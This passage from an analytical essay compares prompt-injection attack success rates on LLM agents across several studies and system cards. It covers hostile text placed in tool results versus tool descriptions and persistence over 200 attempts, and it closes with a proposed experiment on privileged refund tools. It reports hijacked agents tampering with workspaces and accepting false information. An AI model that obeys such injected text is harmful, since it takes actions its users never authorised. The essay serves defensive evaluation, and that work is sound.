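In the tests by Watson and colleagues, Claude never obeyed an instruction to override its original task, but it accepted false information in 45% of trials. GPT-4o accepted it in every trial. A request to correct a figure looks like ordinary office work rather than an attack. GrantBox's malicious requests all came with a plausible reason, which may have raised its attack success rates. Its highest rates were mostly for tampering with a user's workspace, for example by mislabelling unfinished tasks. The models asked for confirmation more often when an action would cause irreversible damage. But the competition also used harmful actions related to the agent's task, so plausibility can't fully explain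 GrantBox's rates.

In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on AgentDojo, placing the same hostile text either in a tool's result or in its description. The rates below are averages over four groups of tasks.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, tool result | Attacks that succeeded, tool description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
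| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| Ministral 3B | 16.6% | 19.8% |

Moving the injected text from tool results to tool descriptions reversed the order of 35 of the 78 pairs of models, or 45%. If the two rankings were unrelated, about half of the pairs would change order, so a model's rank in one test barely predicted its rank in the other. GPT-5.4 had a perfect score when the text was in tool results, but it was more vulnerable than the 3-billion-parameter Ministral when the text was in tool descriptions.

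The comparison between models is rougher than the comparison within each model, because some models ran on more tasks than others and all the attacks followed one template. The result matters most to developers who connect third-party MCP servers. The shop writes its own tool descriptions, so an outsider would have to attack through orders, emails and other content.

The competition's rates divide successes by all attempts, including participants' early experiments. Participants submitted only 67,634 of these attempts for judging, and 12.8% of those succeeded. Although only 0.5% of all attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 worked, someone broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). For a payment tool, the share of scenarios that an attacker eventually breaks is more relevant than the share of attempts that succeed.

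VentureBeat reports a similar contrast for Claude Opus 4.6, citing the system card (the developer's safety report) that Anthropic published in February 2026. Against agents that operate a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

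To count as a success in the competition, an attack generally had to trigger the harmful action and keep the agent's reply from revealing it. Counting only the action would raise the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 8.5% to about 16%. For privileged tools, the action alone is the better measure, because the shop loses the same amount whether or not the agent mentions the refund. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they judged whether an attack on GrantBox succeeded. This omission is serious because a loose definition of success can inflate the rate, as Shaw found.

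GrantBox tested models without added defences, which can lower attack success. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a browser from 80.4% to 7.4%. But a defence may cover only one route of injection. Sakib and colleagues tested three models on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Repeating the user's request lowered the success rate of attacks through tool results from 18.1% to 10.4%, but attacks through tool descriptions succeeded 54.6% of the time with this defence and 51.1% without it.

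The agent software can matter too. *INFUSE* took attacks that had worked with its simple shell agent and replayed them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, using the same models. Only 22% worked again. Some of that drop may be due to chance, because many of the competition's successful attacks also failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model.

None of this fully explains why GPT-5 did so much worse in GrantBox. A language model wrote the attacks there, and nobody refined them against GPT-5, so persistence can't be the reason. The number of tools, the plausible wording and the undefined measure of success remain possible causes, and GrantBox's published results can't separate them.

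### Results for newer models

Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported much lower rates for newer models than GrantBox found, though each developer used its own tests.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injection by an automated attacker | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Indirect injection | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Indirect injection | 2.94% |
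| Claude Mythos Preview | Computer use, one attempt, extended thinking | 0.43% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browser use, no safeguards | 0.68% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |

The GPT-5.6 figures come from an August 2026 update to OpenAI's system card, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The direct attacks came from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find them. As in the shop example, the user tries to override higher-ranked instructions. A rate of 0.05% is one success in 2,000 attempts, far lower than any rate for the small models that failed under instructions in the previous section. But the comparison holds only if the shop's instructions state who may have a refund.

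Indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 75 times as often as direct ones. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes fifty has about a 2.5% chance of at least one success at the direct rate and an 85% chance at the indirect rate. OpenAI measured these rates in its own test environments, so they don't give the chance that someone will break into a deployed system.

Anthropic's figures are the strongest evidence that newer models can close most of the gap. In the computer-use test, attacks succeeded 0.43% of the time against Mythos Preview and 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6. In a browser without safeguards, they succeeded in 1 of 148 cases (0.7%) against Mythos Preview and in 80.4% of cases against Opus 4.6. The exact 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's browser rate extends to about 3.7%, but the difference between the models is far too large to be chance.

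Digital Applied (2026), a company that reviewed the Fable 5 system card, gives the model's coding result as 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with different safeguards, had the best result so far on an external injection benchmark from Gray Swan, which ran the competition.

Figures from different system cards don't form a reliable trend. VentureBeat reports no successful injections in 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, which would make the later Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 look worse. A harder test is a more likely explanation than a decline across two generations of models. The models in the table are also no longer the latest. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

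### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could answer the question by giving small and frontier models the same privileged tools, the same runtime and the same written rules about who may use them. Each task would need three versions:

- An entitled caller asks for the privileged action. In the shop, a staff member requests a valid refund.
- A caller without the right asks for it, as when a customer demands a refund that only staff may issue.
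- An entitled caller asks for something else, and hostile text tries to trigger the action, as in the staff member's summary of complaints.

The valid request shows whether the model can use the tool at all, which qwen2.5-coder could not do in Shaw's test. The other two versions distinguish a caller who exceeds their own rights from an agent that someone else has hijacked. The frontier tests described above don't make this distinction.

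The attackers should be able to adapt to each model. Google DeepMind (2025) recommends adaptive attacks, and the competition results show why a fixed set is inadequate. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A frontier model could therefore pass a test made of attacks written for a weaker model and still be vulnerable to attacks designed for it. Every model should face the same attackers, with the same time and feedback.

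The main result should be a curve instead of a single rate. For model $m$ and $N$ tasks, let $B_m(k)$ be the share of tasks in which at least one of the first $k$ attempts made the runtime execute the forbidden call:

$$B_m(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{task } i \text{ broken within } k \text{ attempts}\big].$$

If attack success stayed near zero for 200 attempts, persistence would gain an attacker little, but if it started near zero and kept climbing, the stronger model would only delay the attacker. The researchers should score the executed call and ignore what the agent writes about it. They should also run the attacks through both tool results and tool descriptions, and repeat them with the safeguards each developer supplies.

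Such an experiment would have to be large. If attackers failed on all of 100 tasks, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of breakable tasks would still reach 3.6%. Lowering the upper end to 1% would take about 370 tasks with no breaches. At 200 attempts per task, that is 74,000 attempts per model. The competition averaged about 21,000 per model, so automated attackers would have to make most of the attempts.

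A permission check should be tested alongside the models. When the caller lacks permission, a correct check keeps $B_m(k)$ at zero for every $k$, so no model can do better. The check does allow the hijacked staff member's refund, and in that case the gap between the small and frontier models' curves would show how much harm a developer could prevent by paying for a stronger model.
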